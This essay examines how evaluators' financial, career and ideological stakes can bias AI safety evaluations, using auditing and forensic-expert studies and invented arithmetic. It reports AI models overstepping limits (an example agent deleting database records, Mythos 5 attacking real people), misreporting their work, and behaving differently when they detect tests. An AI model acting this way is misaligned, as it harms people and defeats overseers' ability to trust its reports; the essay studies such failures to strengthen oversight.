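# Keeping evaluators' own stakes out of judgments of AI safety

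## What evaluators judge, and what counts as a stake

A safety evaluation is a set of tests used to judge whether an AI model could cause serious harm. Developers and outside testers usually run it before release, and the results help determine whether the model is released as it is, released with stricter safeguards or withheld. Software does much of the testing, but people choose what to test, what counts as a failure and how many failures are too many. Many of these people gain if the model passes. They may own shares in the developer, face a release date, have built the model or need the developer's permission to test the next one. Even an honest evaluator whose job is to find failures may therefore hope not to find any. Auditors, doctors and forensic scientists have faced this problem for much longer.

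### The steps of an evaluation

An *overseer* is anyone whose judgment helps decide whether a model counts as safe, from the person who grades one test run to the executive who approves the release. *Evaluators* are the overseers who design, run or interpret the tests, whether they work at the developer or outside it. A *red-teamer* is an evaluator whose job is to make the model fail.

Much of the public detail about this work comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models from the major developers. According to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, evaluators start by mapping the routes by which a model's abilities could lead to harm, such as help with a cyberattack, and deciding which deserve the limited testing time. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* separates tests of capability (could the model do this?) from tests of propensity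 (would it?). At a developer, employees choose which risks to test. UK AISI says outside evaluators have the advantage of being able to choose risks without a conflict of interest.

Specialists then write the tests. Because nobody can safely check whether a model would help cause a disaster, they write stand-in tasks and must judge how closely each one resembles the real thing. Fixed tests are only part of current practice. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also lists monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers look for bad behaviour.

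The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out what the model can do or is inclined to do. Evaluators vary the prompts, give the model tools, train it further or try to break its safeguards. Someone has to decide when they have tried hard enough. UK AISI admits that its own methods fall far short of the most a determined user could get out of a model. An evaluator who stops early finds fewer failures, and the results don't show what was left untried.

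Each test run leaves a *transcript*, a record of what the model was asked and what it did. A *grader*, either a person or another AI model, decides whether the transcript shows a failure. One exercise in UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* produced 6,390 transcripts from 71 hacking tasks, many as long as a novel. Because the volume is so large, AI graders do much of the reading, but people write the graders' instructions and check their verdicts. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, advise evaluators to read a sample of transcripts themselves, including runs that barely passed or barely failed.

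UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* shows how much an automatic grader depends on human judgment. Staff first had to define cheating, roughly as reaching a goal by a shortcut that the task's rules or scope did not allow. They revised the AI grader several times so that it would flag acceptable behaviour less often, then ran it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how much it missed. They still present their figures as a lower bound.

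Finally, overseers compare the result with a *threshold*, a level set in advance at which a model fails or needs stricter safeguards. O'Brien notes that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all link release decisions to risk thresholds. Evaluators write the report, but executives at the developer make the decision. Outsiders also have some part in the process. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators that would examine the company's models and monitoring systems from the inside.

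### Stakes, misses and false alarms

A *stake* is anything an overseer gains or loses from the verdict on a model: money, career, access, reputation, friendship or conviction. Conviction is included because stakes can bias an overseer toward judging a model unsafe as well as safe. A researcher who has warned for years that a developer is reckless has something to lose if its new model turns out to be safe.

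An overseer has a *conflict of interest* when they have a duty to judge accurately and a stake that could bias their judgment. An evaluator who owns a million dollars of the developer's shares has a conflict of interest even if all their judgments are correct.

Evaluations can go wrong in two ways. A *miss* is a real failure that the evaluation does not count as one, and a *false alarm* is acceptable behaviour that it counts as a failure. The *detection rate* is the share of real failures that the evaluation catches. Evaluators seldom know this rate, because they would first have to know how many real failures there were.

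An invented case makes the arithmetic concrete. A developer wants to release a coding agent, an AI model that works on software with little supervision. Its evaluators collect 2,000 transcripts, and 40 of them (2%) contain a serious failure. Under the developer's rule, the model fails if more than 1% of transcripts show one, so 21 counted failures are enough. Assume that there are no false alarms. The number of counted failures is then 40 times the detection rate:

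| Detection rate | Failures counted | Share of 2,000 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 2.0% | fails |
| 75% | 30 | 1.5% | fails |
| 50% | 20 | 1.0% | passes |
| 40% | 16 | 0.8% | passes |

The model should fail, but it passes if the evaluation misses just 20 of the 40. Those 20 errors are 1% of all the grades, so an evaluation can grade 99% of its transcripts correctly and still lead to the release of a model that should have failed under the evaluation's own rule. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the verdict is right.

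The assumption about false alarms is a simplification, because false alarms could hide misses. With 18 real failures and 5 false ones, the total would be 23, and the model would fail partly for the wrong reasons.

### Four ways to miss the same failure

Suppose that in one of the 40 transcripts, the agent is told to speed up a company's software tests and to leave the live customer systems alone. It finds a password to the customer database in an old file and writes in its reasoning that the database is probably a staged copy. It logs in, deletes some records that were slowing the job down, finishes, and reports success without mentioning the deletion. The grading instructions define a serious failure as an unauthorised action that could do lasting damage. The database was a dummy, as it had to be in a test.

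A real incident suggests that this is a serious failure. In July 2026, during a UK AISI hacking test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, while stating that they were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in a safe simulation and added to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person. With all 16 added, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm someone real, but it still attacked in every run. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the setting simulated. On that view, the agent's remark about a staged copy does not excuse its behaviour.

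A grader could still let the transcript through, and there are four quite different ways for the failure to escape the count.

The grader might lie. This grader thinks that the deletion is a serious failure and records it as acceptable.

The grader might engage in *motivated reasoning*, which means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. This grader hopes the release will go ahead, so the remark about a staged copy seems important. The grader reasons that the instruction mentioned live systems and that a dummy database is not one, then marks the transcript acceptable and believes it. Each step is defensible on its own, and the written record looks just like that of an honest close call. The bias would show only if the same grader rejected the same excuse in a transcript from a competitor's model.

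The grader might make a mistake that has nothing to do with a stake. The deletion is one line in a very long document, and 49 of the 50 transcripts in the example contain nothing wrong. The grader might also not know the software well enough to see what the command did. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 paid online raters on safety-related questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. Committees of three raters got 62.5% of the items right. The researchers had picked tasks that were hard for both people and AI models, so this is not an error rate for ordinary grading, but it does show that people with no model to release can still make many mistakes. AI help did not reliably fix this. On items that the AI model Sonnet got wrong, unaided committees were right 36.7%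 of the time, and committees that saw Sonnet's suggested answers were right 20.6% of the time, though the study could not establish that the suggestions caused the drop.

This kind of mistake can look a lot like motivated reasoning. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) describes skimming test runs of an Anthropic model that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. The model's account of its work sounded so honest that the grader seemed wrong, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. The blogger was building a benchmark for cheating and, if anything, had more to gain from finding it than from dismissing it.

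The fourth possibility is that the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. It then leaves the database alone, and the grader correctly marks a clean transcript as acceptable. The failure appears only after release, so the fault lies with the evaluation as a whole. peralice found that adding one line stating that the environment measured agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating in one test from 34% of runs to 7%, but barely changed the previous version's rate (57% to 53%). The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

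Other evidence on test awareness is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where its reasoning included suspicion of a test and in 39% of the others, but the researchers found no systematic effect of awareness on outcomes. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found instead that all six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for, correctly or incorrectly, made a large one.

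Test awareness can distort a result in either direction, so some evaluators have declined to draw conclusions. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of part of their analysis because it recognised the simulation too often. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator refused, for a similar reason, to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model.

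The four causes need different remedies. Shorter shifts help a tired grader but don't correct the bias of one who wants the model to pass. More realistic tests may fool a model that suspects it is being tested, but they don't change what the grader hopes to find. Protections against stakes mainly target motivated reasoning, because honest people cannot report a bias they do not notice. The causes can also interact. A grader who hopes for a pass has a plausible reason to say "acceptable" when the transcript is ambiguous or the model mentions that it might be in a test.

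### Human judgment as a research problem

Some AI safety researchers themselves see human judgment as a weak point in their field. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, a UK AISI paper, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that human judgments enter at every stage, from choosing training data to auditing finished systems, and that their cognitive and social properties "remain strikingly under-examined". They name five bottlenecks in human supervision, the first of which is biased and context-sensitive judgment. The others are conflicting values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and a lack of the expertise needed to check the work.

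UK AISI also invites outside researchers to work on the problem. Its *Cognitive Science* agenda asks, among other things, whether it helps to give more weight to confident raters, to let raters talk before they judge or to give them more time. It also asks how auditors can stay alert when nearly everything they see is fine. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a related workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, notes that psychologists have spent decades documenting distortions such as anchoring (when an irrelevant first number pulls an estimate towards it), but that AI researchers have rarely applied this work to open-ended text.

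Most of this concerns people who rate a model's answers in order to train it. The agenda lists odd prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots as sources of systematic human error. It does not list a stake in the verdict, although that could easily contribute to several of these.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on release decisions. It is mainly about AI systems that do safety research, but part of its argument applies to any overall safety assessment. Somebody has to judge how much a set of stand-in tests reveals about real behaviour, and then combine many pieces of evidence whose errors may be correlated. The paper calls these tasks "fuzzy", meaning that the criteria are unclear and human judgment about them is systematically flawed. It names biases shared by human researchers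 as one source of correlated error. A common stake would be an obvious source of such a bias. If ten employees own stock in the same company and face the same release date, their errors will tend to lean the same way, and averaging their opinions will not cancel the errors out.

### Judging protections from other fields

Most of the evidence on protections against evaluators' stakes comes from auditing, medicine, forensic science and psychology. Whether a given protection would also work in AI safety evaluation depends on the answers to three questions.

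Whether evidence from another field applies here depends partly on whether the stake acts on the same kind of judgment. An auditor deciding whether a client's optimistic valuation is acceptable applies a loose standard to an ambiguous case, much as the grader of the database transcript does. A fingerprint examiner answers a narrower question, whether two marks match. Evidence from fingerprint work may apply to grading single transcripts but be of little use for choosing which risks to test.

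When a judgment can later be checked against the truth, people can learn from their errors and researchers can measure whether a protection reduced them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks safe feedback of this sort, since an overly optimistic assessment could put a dangerous model into use before anyone catches the mistake. Judgments of single transcripts are easier to check, because a second expert can reread the transcript, while the verdict on the whole model is the hardest to check.

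Evaluators must be able to carry out a protection within a release schedule and under commercial secrecy. UK AISI's plan allows one to two weeks for a light, automated round of tests, including the report, and several weeks for the most thorough kind. Its staff use code names for the developers and limit information to those who need it. O'Brien writes that outside evaluators already lack the time and access for rigorous testing. Even a protection with excellent evidence from medicine could be unusable here if it takes six months or requires showing transcripts of an unreleased model to dozens of strangers.

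## How wanting a pass leads evaluators to miss failures

An evaluation involves many small decisions, most of which have more than one defensible answer. An evaluator who hopes for a pass can choose the more lenient answer each time, and so count fewer failures without recording anything they believe to be false.

### Where failures go missing

The bias can start with the choice of tests. The team evaluating the coding agent cannot try every situation, so it has to choose. It could put the agent under pressure, with a tight deadline and a password left in an old file, or it could set simple tasks in which the permitted route is also the easiest. A team that wants a pass can reasonably defend the simple tasks by arguing that the harsh scenarios look contrived, that few customers leave passwords in old files, and that the agent might recognise a trap. These points may all be true, but the 40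 failures in the example are only the ones that appeared in the chosen tests. If gentler tests had produced 15, the model would have passed even with perfect grading.

Evaluators also have to decide when to stop looking. Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied this kind of decision in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes the psychologist Dan Gilbert's description of the experiment. Ditto and Lopez told participants that a saliva test would show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put saliva on a strip and waited to see if it turned green. Some believed that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People hoping for green waited a lot longer before accepting the result than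 people hoping not to see it.

In another of their experiments, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about the student, one at a time, and could stop once they reached a firm conclusion. The information strongly suggested that the student was unintelligent. Participants who liked the student kept turning over cards, apparently hoping for something better, while those who disliked the student stopped after a few.

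A red-teamer looking at clean results is in much the same position as someone looking at the blank strip. One who wants the model to pass can welcome the results and quickly accept them, while one who wants to break the model has a reason to try another attack. Both have read the results correctly, but the second will probably find more failures.

Wanting a pass can also affect how a grader reads an ambiguous transcript. In the database case, the agent's remark about a staged copy gave the grader a reason to excuse the deletion. The agent's final report also didn't mention that it had deleted records, which a grader could read as brevity or concealment, depending on how charitable they were.

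Finally, the team checks surprising results for bugs. This is good practice, because a broken test environment can make a well-behaved model look bad. But checking only the alarming results biases the failure count. Re-checking transcripts that a grader marked as failures can only lower the count, while re-checking those marked acceptable can only raise it. Even honest reviewers occasionally make mistakes in both directions, so a team that re-checks only the failures will sometimes throw out a real one and will never recover one that the grader missed. The count drifts down even if every check is careful, unless a rule makes the team re-check both kinds equally.

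*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviews research on what people remember, what information they seek out and how they judge information. People remember welcome information slightly better on average, though the effect varies between studies. They also tend to seek out welcome information, again with a lot of variation, and researchers have found this even in clinical psychologists making diagnoses. The evidence is clearest for judgment, where people rate the same kind of information more favourably when it suits them. On this evidence, the case for biased grading is somewhat stronger than the case for biased choice of tests.

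The review also describes two accounts of biased judgment. People may apply different standards to welcome and unwelcome information, or they may apply similar standards but examine unwelcome information much harder. Both could happen in the same evaluation. A grader who accepts the staged-copy excuse only for their own company's model is applying a different standard, while a team that looks for bugs only when a model fails is examining unwelcome results harder.

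### Why ambiguity matters

Even evaluators who want a pass can't believe whatever they like. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people who want a particular conclusion still try to be rational, and believe it "only to the extent that reason permits". They look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and draw the conclusion only if they can find one.

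Wanting a conclusion to be true biases the search for reasons to believe it. Kunda gives the example of people who want to believe they will do well academically. They may recall more of their successes than their failures, and may come up with a theory about why their personality suits them to study. Each memory can be accurate and the theory plausible. Their reasoning feels objective to them because they don't notice that they have consulted only part of what they know, and that with a different wish they might have built an equally good case for the opposite conclusion.

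If Kunda is right, a stake should have little effect on how a grader judges a blatant failure. If the coding agent writes in its reasoning that the database is live and off limits, then deletes the records anyway, even a grader who badly wants a pass would struggle to find an excuse. The transcript with the staged-copy remark is different because it already contains an excuse. How many failures motivated grading can hide therefore depends on how many are ambiguous. If only 10 of the 40 failures were ambiguous and the grader made no other mistakes, at least 30 would remain and the model would fail. Motivated grading alone could produce a pass only if at least 20 of the 40 were ambiguous.

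Hutmacher and colleagues likewise report that motivated reasoning seems to be most common when information is ambiguous. They add that people may eventually give up a preferred view when the evidence against it is overwhelming, and that people tend to avoid beliefs that everyday life would quickly prove wrong. For example, there is little point in believing that you are a brilliant athlete if your next race will show otherwise.

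That last limit gives less protection in safety evaluation than in sport. A grader who wrongly excuses the database deletion may never learn of the mistake, because the release might go well for months, or the same fault might cause damage that nobody traces back to the test.

Hutmacher and colleagues review mixed evidence on whether ability and training protect people from this bias. In some studies, people with better scientific reasoning showed less of it, while in others they used their ability to defend what they already thought. They also discuss a proposal that the bias is strongest for beliefs that are central to a person's identity. If so, an employee who joined a developer because it seemed unusually careful might find a failed safety test hard to accept, even without owning any shares.

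### Auditors and the client's books

An auditor seldom works out a company's accounts from scratch. The company proposes a treatment, and the auditor decides whether the rules permit it.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five short cases on matters such as when to record revenue and how to treat research costs. The researchers chose these cases because the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half of the auditors read that the company in question had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor considering investing in it. All of them then said whether the company's accounting complied with the rules and what the right figure would be. Nine auditors later asked the researchers to exclude their answers.

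Across five cases, auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for the investor (p = .037, meaning that if the employer made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance in about 4% of such experiments). The auditors' own figures also favoured the company slightly more when they worked for it, but Moore and colleagues report this difference as not significant (p = .081). The test statistic printed beside that p-value would give about .046 instead, so at least one of the two numbers must be wrong. It did not matter whether auditors worked out their own figure before or after judging the company's.

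The effect is modest, and only one of the two measures reached significance, and only narrowly. But the experiment gave the auditors very little reason to be biased. They had no real client, no fee at risk and no need to defend their answers to anybody. They also had good reason to be strict. They had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias", and had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice. Several worried that this history would reflect badly on them. They rejected the accounting in nearly three quarters of their judgments. A real client might have biased them more, though real auditors also face lawsuits and damage to their reputations if they approve bad accounts.

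The study had no group of auditors without an employer, so the gap could come from leniency towards the company, extra caution on behalf of the investor, or both. The distinction matters for safety evaluation because leniency leads to missed failures, while excessive caution leads to false alarms.

### When people are paid to be accurate

Moore and colleagues ran two further experiments to test whether people shade their public verdicts to please whoever hired them while still knowing the truth privately. If so, honest evaluators would only need permission to speak freely. Each experiment used 112 paid volunteers recruited through local newspapers and university campuses.

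In the first of these, they put people in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information about a company called E-Settle. Each agent gave their buyer or seller a public opinion of the company's value, then wrote a private estimate that only the experimenter would see, with instructions to be as impartial as they could. A panel of eight accounting and finance professors had valued the company at $14 million, and any agent whose private estimate came within $3 million of that figure earned an extra $3.

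Even in their private estimates, sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The gap is hard to explain as deliberate distortion, since the agents gave up money by being wrong and their buyer or seller would never see the number.

The researchers also varied how they paid the agents. Some received a fixed $9, some a payment that depended on the sale price, and some hoped their buyer or seller would reward them with future business. The method of payment made no significant difference to the private gap, and even agents on the fixed fee leaned towards their own side. So people can become biased even when their pay doesn't depend on their answer. It is much less clear whether money adds to the bias, because the experiment had only 56 agents across six combinations of role and payment. With about nine people in each, it could easily have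 missed a real effect.

The agents knew that their role had influenced them, but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million on average, when their estimates actually averaged $4.2 million below the experts' figure. An evaluator who sincerely reports feeling only slightly biased may be making the same mistake.

The final experiment gave every agent the same fixed fee and varied how well they knew the person they worked for. Some agents never met this person, some sat beside them and exchanged paperwork, and some spent a few minutes getting to know them. Sellers' agents again gave higher private estimates than buyers' agents, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Closer acquaintance did not significantly widen this gap. Agents who never met their buyer or seller leaned less, by $1.4 million on average against $3.5 million for the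 others, but this difference could easily be chance (p = .11). The agents were also overconfident. When offered a bet on their own accuracy, 57% bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, but only 25% of all agents were.

Wanting a particular outcome may not explain the whole gap. The agents had publicly taken a side before they gave their private estimates, and Moore and colleagues suggest that arguments for that side then came to mind more easily. The closest equivalent in AI would be an evaluator who has told colleagues for weeks that the model looks fine and must now grade the last batch of transcripts.

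### Forensic experts and the side that hired them

Volunteers valuing an imaginary company have little training and little to lose. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) ran a more realistic test with experienced professionals in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous certain sex offenders were, for what the experts believed was a real legal case. The researchers led some to believe they were consulting for the prosecution and others for the defence, but gave everyone the same files.

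Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes how the deception worked. The experts received free training on two standard scoring tools. About three weeks later they returned to meet a lawyer, who spoke to them for 15 minutes on behalf of one side and then left them to score the files. Only four of the 108 experts guessed that they were being deceived.

One of the tools was the PCL-R, a checklist for psychopathic traits that leaves a good deal to the scorer's judgment. On all three main cases, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. The researchers then compared every pairing of a prosecution expert with a defence expert, as a court might hear them. In 29% of the pairings, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher. Ordinary variation between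 scorers should produce a gap that large, in that direction, in fewer than 3% of pairings. Six points can matter a lot because a score of 30 or more is usually treated as a sign of danger.

The other tool, the Static-99R, is more standardised, and the differences on it were smaller. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) reports that the significant differences on the PCL-R ranged from 0.55 to 0.85 standard deviations, while the differences on the Static-99R ranged from 0.14 to 0.42 and were not statistically significant. This roughly fits Kunda's argument, because a looser tool gives scorers more room to find a reason for the score they want. It also suggests that a grading instruction such as "mark unauthorised actions that could do lasting damage" may be more vulnerable to this bias than a checklist item on whether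 the agent used a password it had not been given.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that not every expert showed the bias. But when the researchers later sent participants their scores, the experts tended to think that other kinds of people were vulnerable to it. Public-sector experts suspected private practitioners, older experts suspected younger ones, and newcomers suspected experienced experts.

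### How a fail becomes a pass

The invented coding agent shows how biases at different steps combine. Its evaluators have 2,000 transcripts containing 40 real failures, and the model fails if they count at least 21. A neutral grader who catches 90% of the failures finds 36. An interested grader, who gives the model the benefit of the doubt on some ambiguous transcripts, finds 28. The interested team then reviews those 28 and wrongly attributes 40% of them to bugs in the test. That leaves about 17, so the model passes.

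| | Neutral | Interested |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 40 | 40 |
| Marked as failures by the grader | 36 | 28 |
| Dismissed as test bugs | 0 | about 11 |
| Failures counted | 36 | about 17 |
| Share of 2,000 | 1.8% | 0.84% |
| Verdict | fails | passes |

The final count is the number of real failures multiplied by the share the grader catches and the share that survives the re-check. For the interested team, that is 40 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 16.8. The model passed only because of both biases. With lenient grading but no dismissals, the count would have been 28, or 1.4%, and the model would have failed. If the 36 failures caught by the neutral grader had gone through the same biased re-check, about 22 would have survived, and the model would have narrowly failed.

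The detection rates in this example are invented, and the experiments do not show that real biases are so large. Moore and colleagues' auditors rejected the accounting 79% of the time when working for an investor and 71% when working for the company, so the company's auditors rejected it about a tenth less often. A bias of that size would cut the neutral grader's 36 failures to 32, and then to 29 at the re-check, which is still a clear fail. The comparison is rough because the auditors' cases had no agreed right answers.

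A small bias matters much more when the model is close to the threshold. Suppose there were 24 real failures instead of 40. A neutral grader who caught 90% would count about 22, and the model would fail. A grader with a stake in the result who marked a tenth fewer would count about 19, and the model would pass. Developers presumably have most reason to argue about models near the threshold, so a modest bias could change some of the decisions that matter.

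### Mixed replications

Later experiments on hired experts have had mixed results. Short had 82 people read a police interrogation, and some also read material from the prosecution or the defence. Those who did tended to side with the team whose material they had seen. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, describe two earlier research projects that used the same case materials and letters from the hiring side, but only one of the projects produced the bias.

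Otzipka and Volbert asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge whether an allegation of child sexual abuse was credible. Each participant read a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyers or the court, and then the same deliberately ambiguous file. Their credibility ratings did not differ significantly according to who had hired them (p = .060). The evidence they picked as most important did differ (p = .047), with those working for the defence choosing more items that counted against the allegation than those working for the alleged victim's side.

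Both results are close to the usual cut-off of .05, so the fact that one falls just above it and the other just below means little. The researchers also wanted at least 206 participants but could not find enough with the right background. Still, the pattern is relevant to safety reports. Wanting a pass might not change an evaluator's overall rating but still lead them to choose examples for the summary that favour a pass, and executives may read little beyond the summary.

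There is fairly good evidence that stakes and affiliations can bias experts, but the size of the bias is uncertain and probably depends a lot on the task. An evaluation team should not assume that a grader with a stake will miss many more failures than one without, but it also has no good reason to assume that the difference is zero.

### Could it just be prior beliefs?

A more basic objection is that what looks like wishful thinking may be ordinary reasoning from different starting beliefs. Kunda notes that critics in the 1970s raised this objection against all the research then available. It applies readily to AI developers, whose employees may want the model to be safe but may also believe it is, perhaps with good reason. They know how it was trained, and they may have seen earlier alarms turn out to be bugs.

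Two evaluators can reason correctly from the same evidence, with no wish about the result, and still reach different verdicts. For example, both might notice an oddity in the test environment while reading an alarming transcript, and agree that the oddity is twice as likely if the alarm comes from a bug as it is if the failure is real. If the first evaluator already thought that half of such alarms were bugs and the second thought that 10% were, then by Bayes' rule the first should now be 67% confident that this one is a bug and the second 18%. The first will probably dismiss the failure, and the second will probably count it.

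Wishes and beliefs usually agree, so they are hard to separate by watching people at work. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a study by Celniker and Ditto (2024) that tried to separate them. Participants first said whether they thought a policy was effective and whether they supported it. They then rated the methods of a fictitious study of the policy, with only some of them knowing its results. Both beliefs and wishes contributed to biased ratings. This supports a role for wishes but doesn't settle the matter, because people may believe a policy works partly because they want it to, or support it partly because they believe it works.

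Random assignment gives stronger evidence that the gap between groups doesn't come from beliefs they already held. Moore and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to an employer, and Murrie and colleagues did the same with forensic experts, so the groups should have started with similar beliefs on average. The gap must therefore come from something that happened after assignment, though not necessarily from wanting a particular result. The lawyer's 15-minute talk may have given the forensic experts ideas about what to look for, and an auditor may reasonably think that an investor deserves extra caution.

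Outside the laboratory, prior beliefs probably explain part of the pattern. Short describes an earlier study by Murrie and colleagues of 23 real trials in Texas, in which prosecution experts gave PCL-R scores about one standard deviation higher than defence experts did, a somewhat larger gap than in the experiment. Lawyers can choose experts who already agree with them. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, points out that studies of real cases cannot explain why experts favour the side that hired them, because they are not true experiments. Short reports that in Neal's survey of 206 forensic psychologists, those who were less supportive of the death penalty were more likely to refuse to work for the prosecution in death penalty cases.

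Something similar could easily happen in AI. People who think a developer is reckless are less likely to take a job there, so its staff may be unusually optimistic about its models even before they receive any shares. Selling the shares would remove a stake but not the optimism. An outside evaluator with different beliefs might help with both problems, provided the developer does not choose outsiders for their optimism.

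None of these experiments involved people judging AI models, so the claim that stakes lead AI safety evaluators to miss failures is an inference from auditors, forensic experts and volunteers. The inference is strongest for grading ambiguous transcripts, the part of the work most like auditing. Choosing which risks to test and deciding that a red-team exercise has gone on long enough have no such close parallel, and the experiment with a paper strip that never turned green is weak evidence about either. Researchers could test the effect on grading directly by giving working evaluators the same transcripts and telling a random half that the model came from their own employer.

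## Listing, declaring and removing evaluators' stakes

Whoever runs an evaluation can start managing the team's stakes by asking every overseer, before anyone has seen a result, what they would gain or lose from each verdict. Asking early matters because whether a tie is relevant enough to mention is a judgment call, and a grader who already knows that the model is close to the threshold may have a reason to decide that the tie isn't relevant.

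### Drawing up the list

Shares are the easiest stake to price. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By 4 December the price had risen about 45%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026). An employee's 10,000 shares would have risen in value from $830,000 to about $1.2 million in roughly two weeks.

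The stake is only the part of that money that the verdict could change. If a model failed its safety tests, and the resulting delay to its release lowered the share price by 5%, the employee would lose about $60,000. Options, which give the holder the right to buy shares at a fixed price, can magnify the effect. If the share price is $120 and the fixed price is $100, the holder gains $20 per share by using the option now. A 5% fall in the share price, to $114, would cut that gain by 30%, to $14.

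Small ties can also add up. MIT's (2017) policy on conflicts of interest in research counts together all the money a researcher receives from one organisation, including pay, sponsored travel and shares. In unclear cases, MIT advises researchers to disclose.

Most other stakes have no price, but an overseer can still write them down:

| Stake | What to write down | Verdict it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
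| Shares and options | Number, fixed prices and earliest sale dates, for this developer and its rivals | Pass; fail if the shares are in a rival |
| Bonus | Any part that depends on the release or on revenue | Pass |
| Release date | Promises made, and what a delay would cost the person | Pass |
| Having built the model | Which parts they designed or trained | Pass |
| Job offers | Offers, applications and informal talks | Pass, if the job is at the developer |
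| Past employment | Employer, role, dates and terms of leaving | Either |
| Family and friends | Anyone close who would gain or lose | Either |
| Donors | Who funds the evaluator's organisation, and what they own | Either |
| Future access | Whether the developer can refuse the next test | Pass |
| Convictions | Public predictions, campaigns and policy positions | Either |

One person can have several stakes. An engineer on the coding agent's team might own shares and also have designed the training meant to stop the agent from exceeding its instructions. If the engineer sold the shares, a failed test would still mean that their own work had failed.

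### Stakes in finding danger

A list of evaluators' stakes needs to include reasons to want a model to fail as well as reasons to want it to pass. An evaluator may need donations, want attention or hope for stricter laws, and an alarming result could help with all of these. In the coding agent example, suppose that the 2,000 transcripts contained only 16 real failures. The model should pass, but an evaluator who wrongly counted five ambiguous transcripts as failures would reach 21 and fail it.

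METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, shows how such a stake can arise without bad intent. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) told donors that each of its main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. One of these was to assess whether the AI industry poses a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems. METR says on its website that this could happen unintentionally and that the world needs early warnings backed by evidence. Several reassuring findings in a row might make the work look less urgent to donors. But METR also has a reason not to exaggerate the risk, because a false alarm could damage its reputation and its relations with developers.

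An evaluator's policy aims can also be a stake. A commenter on *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people will probably come to regret honest communication that made them less afraid of AI and more complacent. An evaluator who believed this would have a reason to dislike an evaluation that found no problems, even if it was correct. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) has a section on reducing political and ideological conflicts, as well as a chapter on financial independence.

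Critics have focused on evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors fund a lot of research on catastrophic risks from AI. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many supposedly independent evaluators grew out of this funding, and that staff move freely between the evaluators, the charities and the AI companies. The head of the evaluation organisation Guidelight, for example, previously advised OpenAI and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a funder linked to effective altruism. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if charities backed by oil investors paid for the oil industry's safety evaluators.

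Bass (2026) goes further in a post on X, claiming that METR is on Anthropic's payroll. Bass argues that a foundation which funds much of this network holds Anthropic shares that grew in value from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. Bass says the same money also pays for journalism about the dangers of AI, so the network sells both the problem and the solution.

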